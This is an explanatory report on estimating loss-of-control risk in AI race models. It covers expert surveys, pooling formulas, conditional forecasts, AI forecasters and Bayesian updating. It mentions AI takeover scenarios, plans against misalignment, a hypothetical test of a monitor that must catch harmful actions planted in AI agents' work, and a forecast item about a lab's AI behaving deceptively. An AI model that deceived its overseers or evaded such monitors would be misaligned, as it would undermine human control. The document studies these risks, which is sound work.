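*Three companies reach AI that fully automates software engineering at the same time. A lottery decides how many months they and all their rivals must wait before building anything stronger. During the wait, safety research continues at 5 percent of current compute. Afterwards, everyone develops at full speed. What is the probability that humans permanently lose control of an AI system before the takeoff period ends?*

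The expert gives an answer for each of four waits, 0, 12, 36 and 120 months. The next table converts one invented expert's answers into cumulative hazard and then into the implied safety yield for each interval.

| Wait | Probability of catastrophe | Cumulative hazard | Yield since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 50% | 0.69 | |
| 12 months | 35% | 0.43 | 4.0% a month |
| 36 months | 22% | 0.25 | 2.3% a month |
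| 120 months | 15% | 0.16 | 0.5% a month |

A constant yield can't reproduce these answers. If the interviewer had asked only about the first year and assumed that its yield of 4 percent a month would continue, the modeled risk after ten years would have been 0.6 percent, while this expert believes it is 15 percent. The interviewer can now ask what the remaining risk consists of. It might be accidents during takeoff that earlier research couldn't prevent, or problems that nobody can study until stronger models exist.

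An expert has only one probability for a single event, so a range around it needs an interpretation. One option is to treat it as a range for the share of 1,000 such takeoffs that would end in catastrophe. Experts should also draw the entire curve of risk against waiting time for each story they consider plausible. Someone unsure whether alignment is easy or hard has two curves in mind, and separate ranges for each waiting time would not show that the curve that starts higher also ends higher.

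*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such an exercise. In this Delphi study, 272 international experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds, both under business as usual and with what the paper calls pragmatic mitigations. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome in 2025 to 2030. Catastrophic outcomes included harms such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than in most race models. Comparing the two scenarios gives the effect of one package of measures, but it can't give the slope of a safety function because the package has no amount of compute, staff or time attached to it.

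### Greenblatt's five plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, estimates the chance of an AI takeover under different levels of effort. He estimates 7 percent under Plan A, the most ambitious, and 75 percent under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The table shows how the plans differ.

| Plan | Who acts | Time or resources for safety |
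|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years, with a slow and controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years of lead |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months of lead |
| D | A small team in a company with little interest in safety | Limited compute |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

The fall from 75 to 7 percent is a drop in cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.07, or about 19-fold. If ten years of research caused the whole drop, the safety yield would be 2.5 percent a month. The yield is lower if Plan A's international cooperation, slower takeoff and lack of a close race also reduce the danger.

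Even 2.5 percent is less than a third of Gan's fitted yield of 8.6 percent. At Gan's yield, ten years of research would cut later hazard about 30,000-fold. Greenblatt's estimates therefore suggest that learning is slower than Gan assumes, or that research doesn't remove some of the danger.

The risk estimates for the plans also have the problem of observing instead of intervening. Governments are more likely to adopt Plan A after a frightening incident, which would be evidence that AI is dangerous, or if they are generally competent, which would make the world safer for other reasons. Two further questions would help separate these effects: how high would the risk be if Plan D's small team had ten years, and how high would it be under Plan A's cooperation with only nine months?

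### What the published probabilities refer to

The figures most often quoted as "the risk from AI" come from different questions. In the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 2,778 researchers divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI. The median for the worst outcome was 5 percent. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* reproduces the wording, which describes that outcome only as "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". On a question specifically about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI, the median was 10 percent. That event is a special case of an extremely bad outcome, so its probability should be lower. The difference in wording probably explains why the median was higher.

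Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) argues that preset scenarios steer researchers toward extreme outcomes. It contrasts the 5 percent figure with a University College London survey in which researchers answered an open question about their concerns and mostly named misinformation, job loss and surveillance. But the two surveys are compatible, since someone can think extinction has a 5 percent chance and still mention job loss first because it is much more likely.

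National security professionals gave lower figures than AI safety leaders. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 40 percent of respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 10 million people by 2050, so the median estimate was below 5 percent.

In 2022 Samotsvety, a small group of experienced forecasters, put the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100 at 25 percent. The AI Futures Project's illustrative figure of 75 percent is for a takeoff at full speed.

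| Source | Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome | Human-level AI exists | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control | None | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Slow progress to 2030 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | The same | Rapid progress to 2030 | 10% |
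| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | None | 25% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | None | 25% |
| AI Futures Project | Irreversible AI takeover | Full-speed takeoff | 75% |

One person could hold several of these views at once. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a full-speed takeoff this century, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if it happens, and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe if it doesn't. Their overall probability of catastrophe is 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 5 = 19 percent. The right input for a race model is the 75 percent, because the model already calculates how fast developers go. Using 19 percent would count the chance of restraint twice.

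In September 2026, the University of Chicago's Clark Center polled its panel of finance experts about financial risk from AI, although Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) opens with the debate about extinction. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026) prints some of the answers. Steve Kaplan agreed that the money invested in AI probably puts the economy at risk, but considered the balance of risk and return extremely favorable. John Cochrane disagreed because he thinks the biggest dangers are those that hit many industries at once, such as war. Neither answer is about loss of control, and agreement that a risk exists doesn't reveal whether an expert thinks its probability is 10 percent or 60 percent.

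### Four ways to pool three numbers

Suppose three experts answer the same question about a full-speed takeoff and give 5, 25 and 75 percent. The result depends on the formula used to combine the answers.

The median is 25 percent and the simple average is 35 percent. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts the probabilities into odds of 1/19, 1/3 and 3, multiplies them and takes the cube root. The result is 0.375, or a probability of 27 percent. The last method averages cumulative hazard. The three hazards are 0.05, 0.29 and 1.39, and their average is 0.575, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.575), or 44 percent.

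The next table changes one expert's answer at a time to show how each formula treats extreme opinions.

| Experts' answers | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Simple average | Average cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 25%, 75% | 25% | 27% | 35% | 44% |
| 0.1%, 25%, 75% | 25% | 9% | 33% | 43% |
| 5%, 25%, 99% | 25% | 55% | 43% | 81% |

Neither change affects the median. The geometric mean of odds gives a lot of influence to anyone whose estimate is close to 0 or 100 percent. This makes sense only if that person has strong evidence that the others lack, which is rare among experts who have read the same essays.

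If one of the three experts is right and the analyst can't tell which, each has a one-in-three chance of being right, so the overall probability is the simple average of their probabilities, 35 percent. Averaging their hazards is the wrong way to handle this disagreement, even though a race model works in hazard. It would be right if the world spent a third of the takeoff under each expert's hazard.

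For decisions, it is better to run the model separately for each expert and average the results. If a measure halves the hazard, the three probabilities fall to 2.5, 13 and 50 percent, an average reduction of 13 percentage points. Averaging before running the model exaggerates the reduction, giving 16 points when starting from the pooled 35 percent and 19 when starting from 44 percent.

### Terrorism insurance and the dispute over subjective probabilities

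Insurers faced a similar shortage of data after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to *Boston-based AIR releases terrorism risk model*, the modeling company AIR hired counter-terrorism specialists from agencies such as the FBI and CIA to help model terrorist attacks, including their frequency and severity. Lyon reports in *Modelling the unthinkable* that Washington's chief insurance regulator, Lawrence Mirel, complained when AIR put the city in its top risk tier. Mirel considered such models inherently unreliable because there was too little data to quantify human behavior.

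A later American program avoids the question of frequency. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes how the Treasury invents a detailed attack each year and requires most insurers in the field to estimate their losses from it. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware takes down a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The program costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

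Carpenter and his coauthors want the government to do the same for AI. They accept that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, making it much harder to estimate than one attack. But they argue that many AI disasters would involve events that insurers already understand, such as large cyberattacks, and that nobody will know the limits without trying. For a race model, the exercise could improve estimates of the harm from smaller catastrophes. It would not help estimate the hazard, because insurers take the scenario as given, or the harm from human extinction, which insured losses don't measure.

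In a 2024 essay on existential risk from AI, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against using subjective probabilities. They say an estimate can be based on how often similar events have happened or on a well-tested theory, as when astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. Neither is available for human extinction from AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, and nobody can check their skill at predicting an event that is rare or can happen only once. A precise-looking number may then give a guess more authority in government than it deserves. The evidence above supports much of this argument. Rewording a question appears to have doubled researchers' median estimate, and the choice of pooling formula changes the answer from 25 to 44 percent.

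The usual reply is that governments make this judgment even if they don't write it down. A regulator that lets a training run go ahead is acting as if the danger were low enough. Stating a figure at least lets critics examine the reasons and assumptions behind it. That doesn't make the figure accurate or justify treating 35 percent as a measurement.

How accurate an estimate a government needs depends on the decision. Suppose a measure halves the hazard, and the government considers its drawbacks as bad as a 2-percentage-point increase in the probability of catastrophe. The measure is worthwhile if the probability without it is above about 4 percent, so all three experts would support it despite their fifteenfold disagreement. If the drawbacks are equivalent to 10 points, the probability has to be above 21 percent, and the expert who says 5 percent would object. The decision depends just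 as much on how effective the measure is. If it removes only a tenth of the hazard, the three experts' estimates imply that the risk falls by 0.5, 2.2 and 3.7 points. The expert at 5 percent would then reject the measure even if its drawbacks were equivalent to only 2 points, and the one at 25 percent would barely accept it.

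## Using forecasts that can be checked

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to catastrophe itself, because nobody can build a track record at predicting human extinction, but forecasters can build one on events that resolve within months. Some of those events bear on the parameters of a race model. For example, if outside testers defeat an important safeguard next spring, a modeler has a reason to lower the safety yield. To calculate the adjustment, an analyst has to score the early forecasts and connect them to the parameter.

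### Scoring rules

The most common score for probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a safeguard a 60 percent chance of passing a test. If it passes, the score is (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. If it fails, the score is 0.6², or 0.36. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

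A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes 60 percent and reports it expects a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Reporting 90 percent would raise the expected score to 0.33. If the organizers used the absolute difference instead of its square, reporting 60 percent would give an expected score of 0.48 and reporting 100 percent would give 0.40, so forecasters would have a reason to exaggerate.

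### From a test result to the safety yield

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. To learn about a parameter, the analyst chooses an early event and asks for the risk of catastrophe if it happens and if it doesn't. The early event has to be precise enough that nobody can dispute the outcome, as in this invented question:

*By June 30, 2027, outside testers will plant 1,000 harmful actions in the work of one named company's AI agents. Will the company's monitor catch at least 990 of them?*

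The analyst combines this with the lottery question from the previous section, in which chance decides how long all developers must wait before the takeoff period begins. An invented expert gives the monitor a 60 percent chance of passing and estimates the risk of catastrophe for two waiting times, both if it passes and if it fails. The last column averages the first two, weighted by the chances of passing and failing.

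| | Monitor passes (60%) | Monitor fails (40%) | Before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no wait | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| Risk after a 12-month wait | 20% | 50% | 32% |
| Implied safety yield | 6.9% a month | 2.3% a month | 4.4% a month |

If the monitor passes, the modeler raises the yield from 4.4 to 6.9 percent a month. If it fails, the modeler lowers the yield to 2.3 percent. Halving the yield in Gan's model doubles the risk that remains with a 12-month pause. But the modeler can use the June result to check only the expert's 60 percent. The four risk estimates, which determine how far the yield moves, are still judgments.

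An analyst with dozens of candidate events needs to know which are worth asking about. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, measure the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about catastrophe that an early event would remove on average. They call this kind of measure "value of information", a term that decision theorists use for the improvement in a decision. If p is a probability, its uncertainty is

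u(p) = −p·ln(p) − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p),

which is largest at 50 percent and zero at 0 and 100 percent. If the early event has probability c, and the risk is p₁ if it happens, p₀ if it doesn't and p overall, the share removed is

1 − [c·u(p₁) + (1 − c)·u(p₀)] / u(p).

The monitor test removes 2.8 percent of the invented expert's uncertainty about a takeoff with no wait, and 7.9 percent of the uncertainty about a takeoff after a year's wait. The second figure is higher because the test is mainly evidence about how much research can achieve. An event that would change the risk enormously but almost certainly won't happen usually removes little uncertainty.

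### What conditional trees found

McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute wanted a systematic way to find informative early events. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The interviewees then named plausible events at successive dates that would change their estimates. These events form a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows the risk after a particular sequence of outcomes.

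The researchers turned the events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list the researchers selected. Eleven experts answered random parts of that list. On average, the superforecasters gave extinction a 0.25 percent chance, and the experts gave it 17 percent.

The table shows some of the results. "Risk multiplied by" is how many times higher the risk of extinction would be if the event happened, averaged over the people who answered.

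| Event | Superforecasters: probability | Risk multiplied by | Experts: probability | Risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps many people from money, voting, movement, the internet, housing or jobs, by 2030 | 16% | 13.4 | 37% | 1.9 |
| Developers or experts conclude that a top lab's AI behaved deceptively in a costly incident, by 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 66% | 1.1 |
| AI arms race with no dominant competitor, by 2030 | 39% | 1.0 | 38% | 1.1 |
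| High compute spending, very difficult alignment and little political attention to safety, by 2070 | 38% | 1.3 | 19% | 4.2 |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence exists by 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 46% | 1.5 |

The first row shows why averages need care. Multiplying 16 percent by 13.4 gives 2.1, which would mean that worlds with this event account for twice the total risk of extinction, which is impossible. This result comes from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5 percent chance but would have raised their estimate of the risk a hundredfold if it happened, from 0.1 to 10 percent. That person's answers are consistent, and the event would remove 25 percent of their uncertainty. The other seven would hardly have changed their estimates on average.

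The arms-race row is the hardest to reconcile with race models. In Gan's model, racing raises the probability of catastrophe from 6 percent under the best common rule to 75 percent, yet neither group thought an arms race would change the risk of extinction much. But only four experts answered, and the question also counted very high private investment with no single dominant company as an arms race. It didn't specify that anyone would neglect safety. In the row that does include neglect of safety, the experts' estimate of the risk rose fourfold, but that row combines neglect with high spending and a hard technical problem, so it can't isolate the effect of safety work.

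Questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The eight superforecasters who rated the shorter list had also helped choose it, which probably favored the interview questions. Their views also changed for reasons that none of the questions captured. When seven of them returned to the subject in early 2024, two had roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events since the first survey, or the exercise of thinking through scenarios, might explain the increases.

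Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a forecasting series that runs until 2100, lets anyone forecast extinction, four of the most informative early events, and the risk of extinction depending on whether each event happens. For a race model, it would be better to forecast the model's own parameters instead of extinction. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends putting one's own probabilities into another person's breakdown of a problem. If forecasters did this for Gan's model, they could find out whether they disagree about the safety yield, the danger at full speed or the contest.

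### A tournament and its later scoring

The best evidence on whether to trust such forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

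Both did badly on AI. The table lists the probabilities they gave to the scores that language models later achieved on three tests, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

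If each row were a yes-or-no question, the specialists' average Brier score would be 0.50 and the superforecasters' 0.77, both far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. Faster progress in language models explains all three results, so they are closer to one large mistake than to three independent ones. The superforecasters made this mistake despite an excellent general record, so a modeler who asks them about takeoff length should check their record on AI questions.

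Their low estimates of extinction risk don't have to be wrong for the same reason. Someone can expect rapid progress and still think that advanced AI will be safe. To find out what divides people on this, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 worried and skeptical forecasters in the spring of 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that theoretical arguments did not usually persuade the skeptics, but that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would. The worried group would become less worried if years of progress went by without such capabilities appearing. The most informative questions for the worried group were about alignment, while those for the skeptics were about lethal technologies and harm that AI had actually done.

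This difference affects the choice of early events for the safety function. A result such as the monitor test might change the worried group's yield a lot but not the skeptics'. An analyst who wants the two groups' estimates to converge should include some events that could change each group's estimates.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can show whether people change their minds as evidence arrives, which a single tournament can't. It is a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, with new questions every month. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a wave of questions about how AI might speed up AI research, which bears directly on the length of takeoff.

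In June 2026, the panel revisited for the first time a question from its first wave in 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the June 2026 wave also covered the arrival of artificial general intelligence and near-term progress on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. Repeated answers let an analyst check whether people who said a certain result would change their estimate did change it.

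The ninth wave produced the forecasts of catastrophe in the previous section. The tenth, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered benefits. Its forecasts for rapid AI progress include a ten-year rise in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can currently eradicate. A race model needs these figures too, because a pause delays the benefits as well as the danger. Gan represents everything lost by waiting as a discount of 0.25 percent a month.

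Even a panel this careful has problems with wording. The institute corrected its launch report, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers noticed an error in how it presented a question that asked panelists to predict other people's judgments.

### Forecasts under three scenarios

The survey by Karger and colleagues is a good template for questions about the safety function. They asked respondents to forecast economic outcomes under three fixed scenarios of AI progress by 2030 and to estimate the probability of each scenario. A modeler could do the same with three levels of safety effort.

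In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3 percent of the economists and AI experts invited completed it, so Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of those invited.

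The economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The next table shows each group's median forecasts of annual US GDP growth from 2045 to 2049 and of the share of American adults who will have a job or be looking for one in 2050.

| Group | GDP growth, all scenarios considered | GDP growth, rapid scenario | Share in labor force, all scenarios considered | Share in labor force, rapid scenario |
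|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists forecast growth only one percentage point higher when they assume rapid AI progress. Their typical range under that assumption is 1 to 7 percent, so most of the uncertainty would remain even if they knew how capable AI would be.

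Karger and colleagues also checked whether each person's answers were consistent, and asked people to revise those that weren't. If someone gives a 20 percent risk under low effort and 10 percent under high effort, their overall risk has to be between 10 and 20 percent. This check catches careless answers, but wrong answers can still pass if they are consistent with each other.

By the end of 2030, at most one of the three scenarios will have happened, so analysts will only ever be able to score the 2030 forecasts made for that scenario. The monitor test has the same limitation. If the monitor passes, nobody will find out whether the expert was right about what would have happened if it had failed.

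### How good AI forecasters are

Surveying people is slow and expensive, especially when a model has a dozen uncertain inputs. AI systems could answer far more questions, and they now do about as well as professionals on short-term ones. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus compared a team of the ten best AI forecasters with a team of ten professionals on 99 questions. It hid the professionals' forecasts so that the AI systems couldn't copy them. On its head-to-head scale, zero means equal performance and negative scores mean the professionals did better. The AI team scored −1.25, with a 95 percent interval from −4.87 to 2.37, up from −20 a year earlier.

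Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the gap for the following season at −0.26, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system, compared with nine in the spring. On September 5, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, the first time an AI had beaten all the human entrants. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winning AI's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

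The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate comparison called ForecastBench and concluded in July that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It objects that an AI system that follows prediction markets will also follow their overreactions to news. *The copier line* supports part of that criticism. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment also cites a large lead for Metaculus's professional forecasters, but they had no such lead in either 2026 season.

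The argument about markets matters for race models because hardly any of their parameters have a market price to copy. A fairer test would use new questions about safeguards, training delays and incidents. Writing such questions need not be a bottleneck, since Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents wrote 1,499 varied forecasting questions and resolved them several months later.

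The clearest advantage of AI forecasts is their low cost. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes paying $8 for a five-minute forecast of whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The AI's estimate was 7 percent, a competing AI's was 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10 percent. A modeler who wanted a probability and two conditional risks for each of 300 early events would need 900 forecasts, which would cost $7,200 at $8 each. A single forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000, according to the Hindustan Times, though they would presumably charge less per question for a large batch. A modeler could also repeat the AI forecasts every month and search all the answers for contradictions.

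Combining more forecasts doesn't always give a better estimate. In Metaculus's summer season, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12, much worse than the ten best. Systems built on similar language models also tend to make the same mistakes. If 300 estimates each have a typical error of 10 percentage points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average still has a typical error of about 7 points. Agreement among Alexander's three forecasters is also weak evidence of accuracy, because they had all read much of the same public information.

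### Rare events and rewards

The Metaculus Cup lasts four months and asks about topics such as oil prices and restrictions on data centers. A forecaster can be excellent at these questions without being able to tell a 1 percent risk from a 0.1 percent risk. Suppose one forecaster gives 1 percent to each of many independent rare events, another gives 0.1 percent, and the first is right. On average, about 210 events would be needed before the record favored the first forecaster by 20 to 1. Forecasters can't be scored on hundreds of events as serious as loss of control. They can be scored on hundreds of smaller incidents, but skill at predicting those is only indirect evidence of skill at predicting the large ones.

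AI forecasters are also largely untested over long horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, believes people still have an edge on questions that take years to resolve, but the Hindustan Times points out that competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

Rewards make the problem worse. Suppose a forecaster believes that catastrophe has a 30 percent chance, and the organizers will pay according to the Brier score once the date has passed. If the catastrophe happens, nobody gets paid. If it doesn't, an answer of 30 percent has a penalty of 0.09 and an answer of zero has none. The Brier score is proper, but this payment scheme isn't, because zero is the most profitable answer whatever the forecaster believes.

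*Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, which rewards top forecasters for predicting one another's judgments. Organizers can pay forecasters immediately, and forecasters have a reason to work out what other careful people will conclude. But someone who believes 30 percent and expects the others to say 10 percent does best by answering 10. The method can suppress a correct minority view, and it would have rewarded anyone who foresaw in 2022 how fast language models would improve very little. Organizers could reduce this problem by also collecting each person's own estimate and publishing it alongside their prediction of the others' judgments.

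### Evidence about a safeguard and the effect of using it

Conditional forecasts, like experts' answers about safety effort, describe what people would observe, not what an intervention would do. McCaslin and colleagues did not require their trees to show causes. Their superforecasters thought extinction less likely if no aligned artificial general intelligence existed by 2070, probably because they took this to mean that no artificial general intelligence existed at all. Preventing people from building an aligned system would not have the same effect. Karger and colleagues give a similar warning about their scenarios. A world with rapid AI progress probably differs from one with slow progress in other ways, so the difference between the forecasts for the two worlds is not purely the effect of AI.

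The same mistake is easy to make with safeguards. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, or hard, with a 70 percent risk. A monitor passes its test 80 percent of the time if alignment is easy and 20 percent if it is hard, but has no effect on the risk. The correct conditional forecasts of catastrophe are 30 percent if the monitor passes and 60 percent if it fails. Requiring monitors to pass the test would not reduce the risk, but a regulator who mistook the difference between the forecasts for the monitor's effect would expect the requirement to halve it. The requirement could also make the test less informative, because companies would train their monitors to pass it.

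Modelers can still use the gap to decide which kind of world to model, as long as they measure the effect of research with a separate question, such as the lottery over waiting times.

Forecasters could also practice on randomized experiments, such as the one described earlier in which a developer gives copies of a model different amounts of safety training. They would predict beforehand how often each group of copies would misbehave. Because every group would produce a result, analysts could score all of the conditional forecasts instead of only one. People and AI systems that did well would show some skill at predicting what safety work achieves, though only for misbehavior in tests of today's models.

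## Combining the evidence and deciding what to learn next

An analyst may have results from an experiment on copies of a model, a panel's estimates and a set of forecasts, all relevant to the safety yield. To use them in a race model, the analyst has to combine them into one probability distribution, run the race model on values from across that distribution, and compare decisions by their results.

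### Updating a parameter

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine evidence. The analyst lists possible values of the parameter and gives each a prior, its probability before the new result. The prior can come from the expert panel. The analyst then works out how likely the observed result would be under each value, multiplies that likelihood by the prior, and rescales the products so they add up to 1.

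Suppose a panel considers yields of 0.043, 0.086 and 0.129 a month equally likely. These are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times Gan's fitted value. A developer then runs the comparison of older and newer safety methods described earlier and finds that a year of research halved the rate of misbehavior. If misbehavior is proportional to hazard, the logarithm of the hazard fell by 0.69. The three yields imply falls of 0.52, 1.03 and 1.55, so the result supports the lowest yield most. The strength of that support depends on the measurement error, for which the table uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 or 0.6.

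| Yield per month | Prior | Updated, error of 0.3 | Updated, error of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.043 | 33% | 61% | 44% |
| 0.086 | 33% | 38% | 39% |
| 0.129 | 33% | 1% | 17% |
| Average hazard left after a year of research | 39% | 50% | 44% |

The larger error may be more realistic. More tests would reduce the random part of the error but wouldn't show whether misbehavior in tests tracks the danger of losing control. An analyst who ignores that doubt will change the estimate too much.

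The prior also has to be based on evidence other than the new result. If the panel had already seen the experiment, multiplying its estimates by the likelihood would count the experiment twice. Similarly, a forecaster who estimates the risk of catastrophe if a monitor passes its test has already accounted for the pass, so the analyst should use that estimate without updating it again on the same result.

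Any value missing from the list has a prior of zero, so no evidence can raise its probability. The list above leaves out zero and also 0.025 a month, the yield implied by Greenblatt's plans if research caused the whole fall in risk.

### Weighting rival curves

The analyst can treat the shape of the safety function the same way, by giving each candidate curve a probability. Three of the curves fitted earlier match for the first year of delay but differ for the second. The second year lowers the probability of catastrophe by 23 percentage points under plain exponential decline, 13 under hyperbolic decline and 9 if a quarter of the hazard is irreducible. The government in that example required a reduction of at least 20 points.

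If the analyst gives plain exponential decline a weight of one half and each of the other two curves a quarter, the expected reduction is 17 points, and the government should refuse. With the remaining weight split evenly, the exponential curve would need a weight of at least 75 percent to change that decision. The government therefore only needs to judge whether the exponential curve deserves that much weight.

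Early data would do little to show which of the three curves is right. They predict that 61, 54 and 55 percent of the original hazard remains after six months. If a study measured 55 percent with a standard error of 10 percentage points, the weight on plain exponential decline would fall only from 50 to 46 percent.

The analyst should run the model separately with each curve and average the results, as with experts who disagree. Near-duplicate curves can distort that average. If the analyst adds two slightly different exponential curves and then weights all five curves equally, the exponential family's share of the total weight rises without any new evidence.

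### Discarding combinations that contradict behavior

Some evidence shows how developers behave but doesn't measure any single parameter. An analyst can use it by drawing many random combinations of parameter values, running the model on each, and keeping the combinations whose results are close enough to the observed behavior. Modelers in other fields call this history matching.

The share of compute that labs spend on research is a natural parameter to study next. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, while Anthropic spent about 60 percent in 2025. These shares include some safety work, and none comes from a takeoff period, so the analyst should put a wide range around them.

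Suppose the analyst keeps every combination in which racing labs spend between 25 and 75 percent of their compute on capability research. With a prize share of 0.5, contest sensitivity κ is then between 0.061 and 0.082 a month in Gan's results, and racing risk is between 66 and 79 percent. Varying κ from half to double its starting value had given a wider range for racing risk, from 49 to 81 percent. Even a rough observation of labs' behavior can therefore narrow the forecast, if labs choose their research shares for the reasons the model assumes.

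The analyst has to keep each surviving combination of inputs together. Research shares restrict only the product of κ and the prize share, so all three pairs listed earlier might survive. If the analyst recorded the two inputs separately and drew from each list independently, the observation would already have ruled out six of the nine possible pairs.

A rejected combination may also reveal a fault in the model, as the short takeoffs did. In Gan's model, labs can't settle at a 50 percent research share either if state hazard, the danger of operating existing models, makes up more than about 79 percent of the danger at full speed. Real labs could still settle there under those conditions, perhaps because they misjudged the danger.

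### Why a best guess is not enough

Running the model once on the average of the parameter distribution usually makes safety research look more effective than it is.

At the fitted yield of 0.086 a month, a year of research leaves 36 percent of later hazard. If the yield is equally likely to be half or 1.5 times that value, its average is unchanged, but the average remaining hazard rises to 40 percent, because the low yield leaves 60 percent and the high yield leaves 21 percent. The low yield raises the remaining hazard by more than the high yield lowers it because each additional month of research removes a share of a smaller remainder.

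The gap grows with time. After three years, 4.5 percent of later hazard remains under the best guess and 11 percent remains on average over both yields. If the danger at full speed is 75 percent, the probabilities of catastrophe are 6 and 13 percent respectively, ignoring exposure during the delay. After ten years, the average is almost 90 times the best guess, and nearly all of that average comes from the possibility that research is slow.

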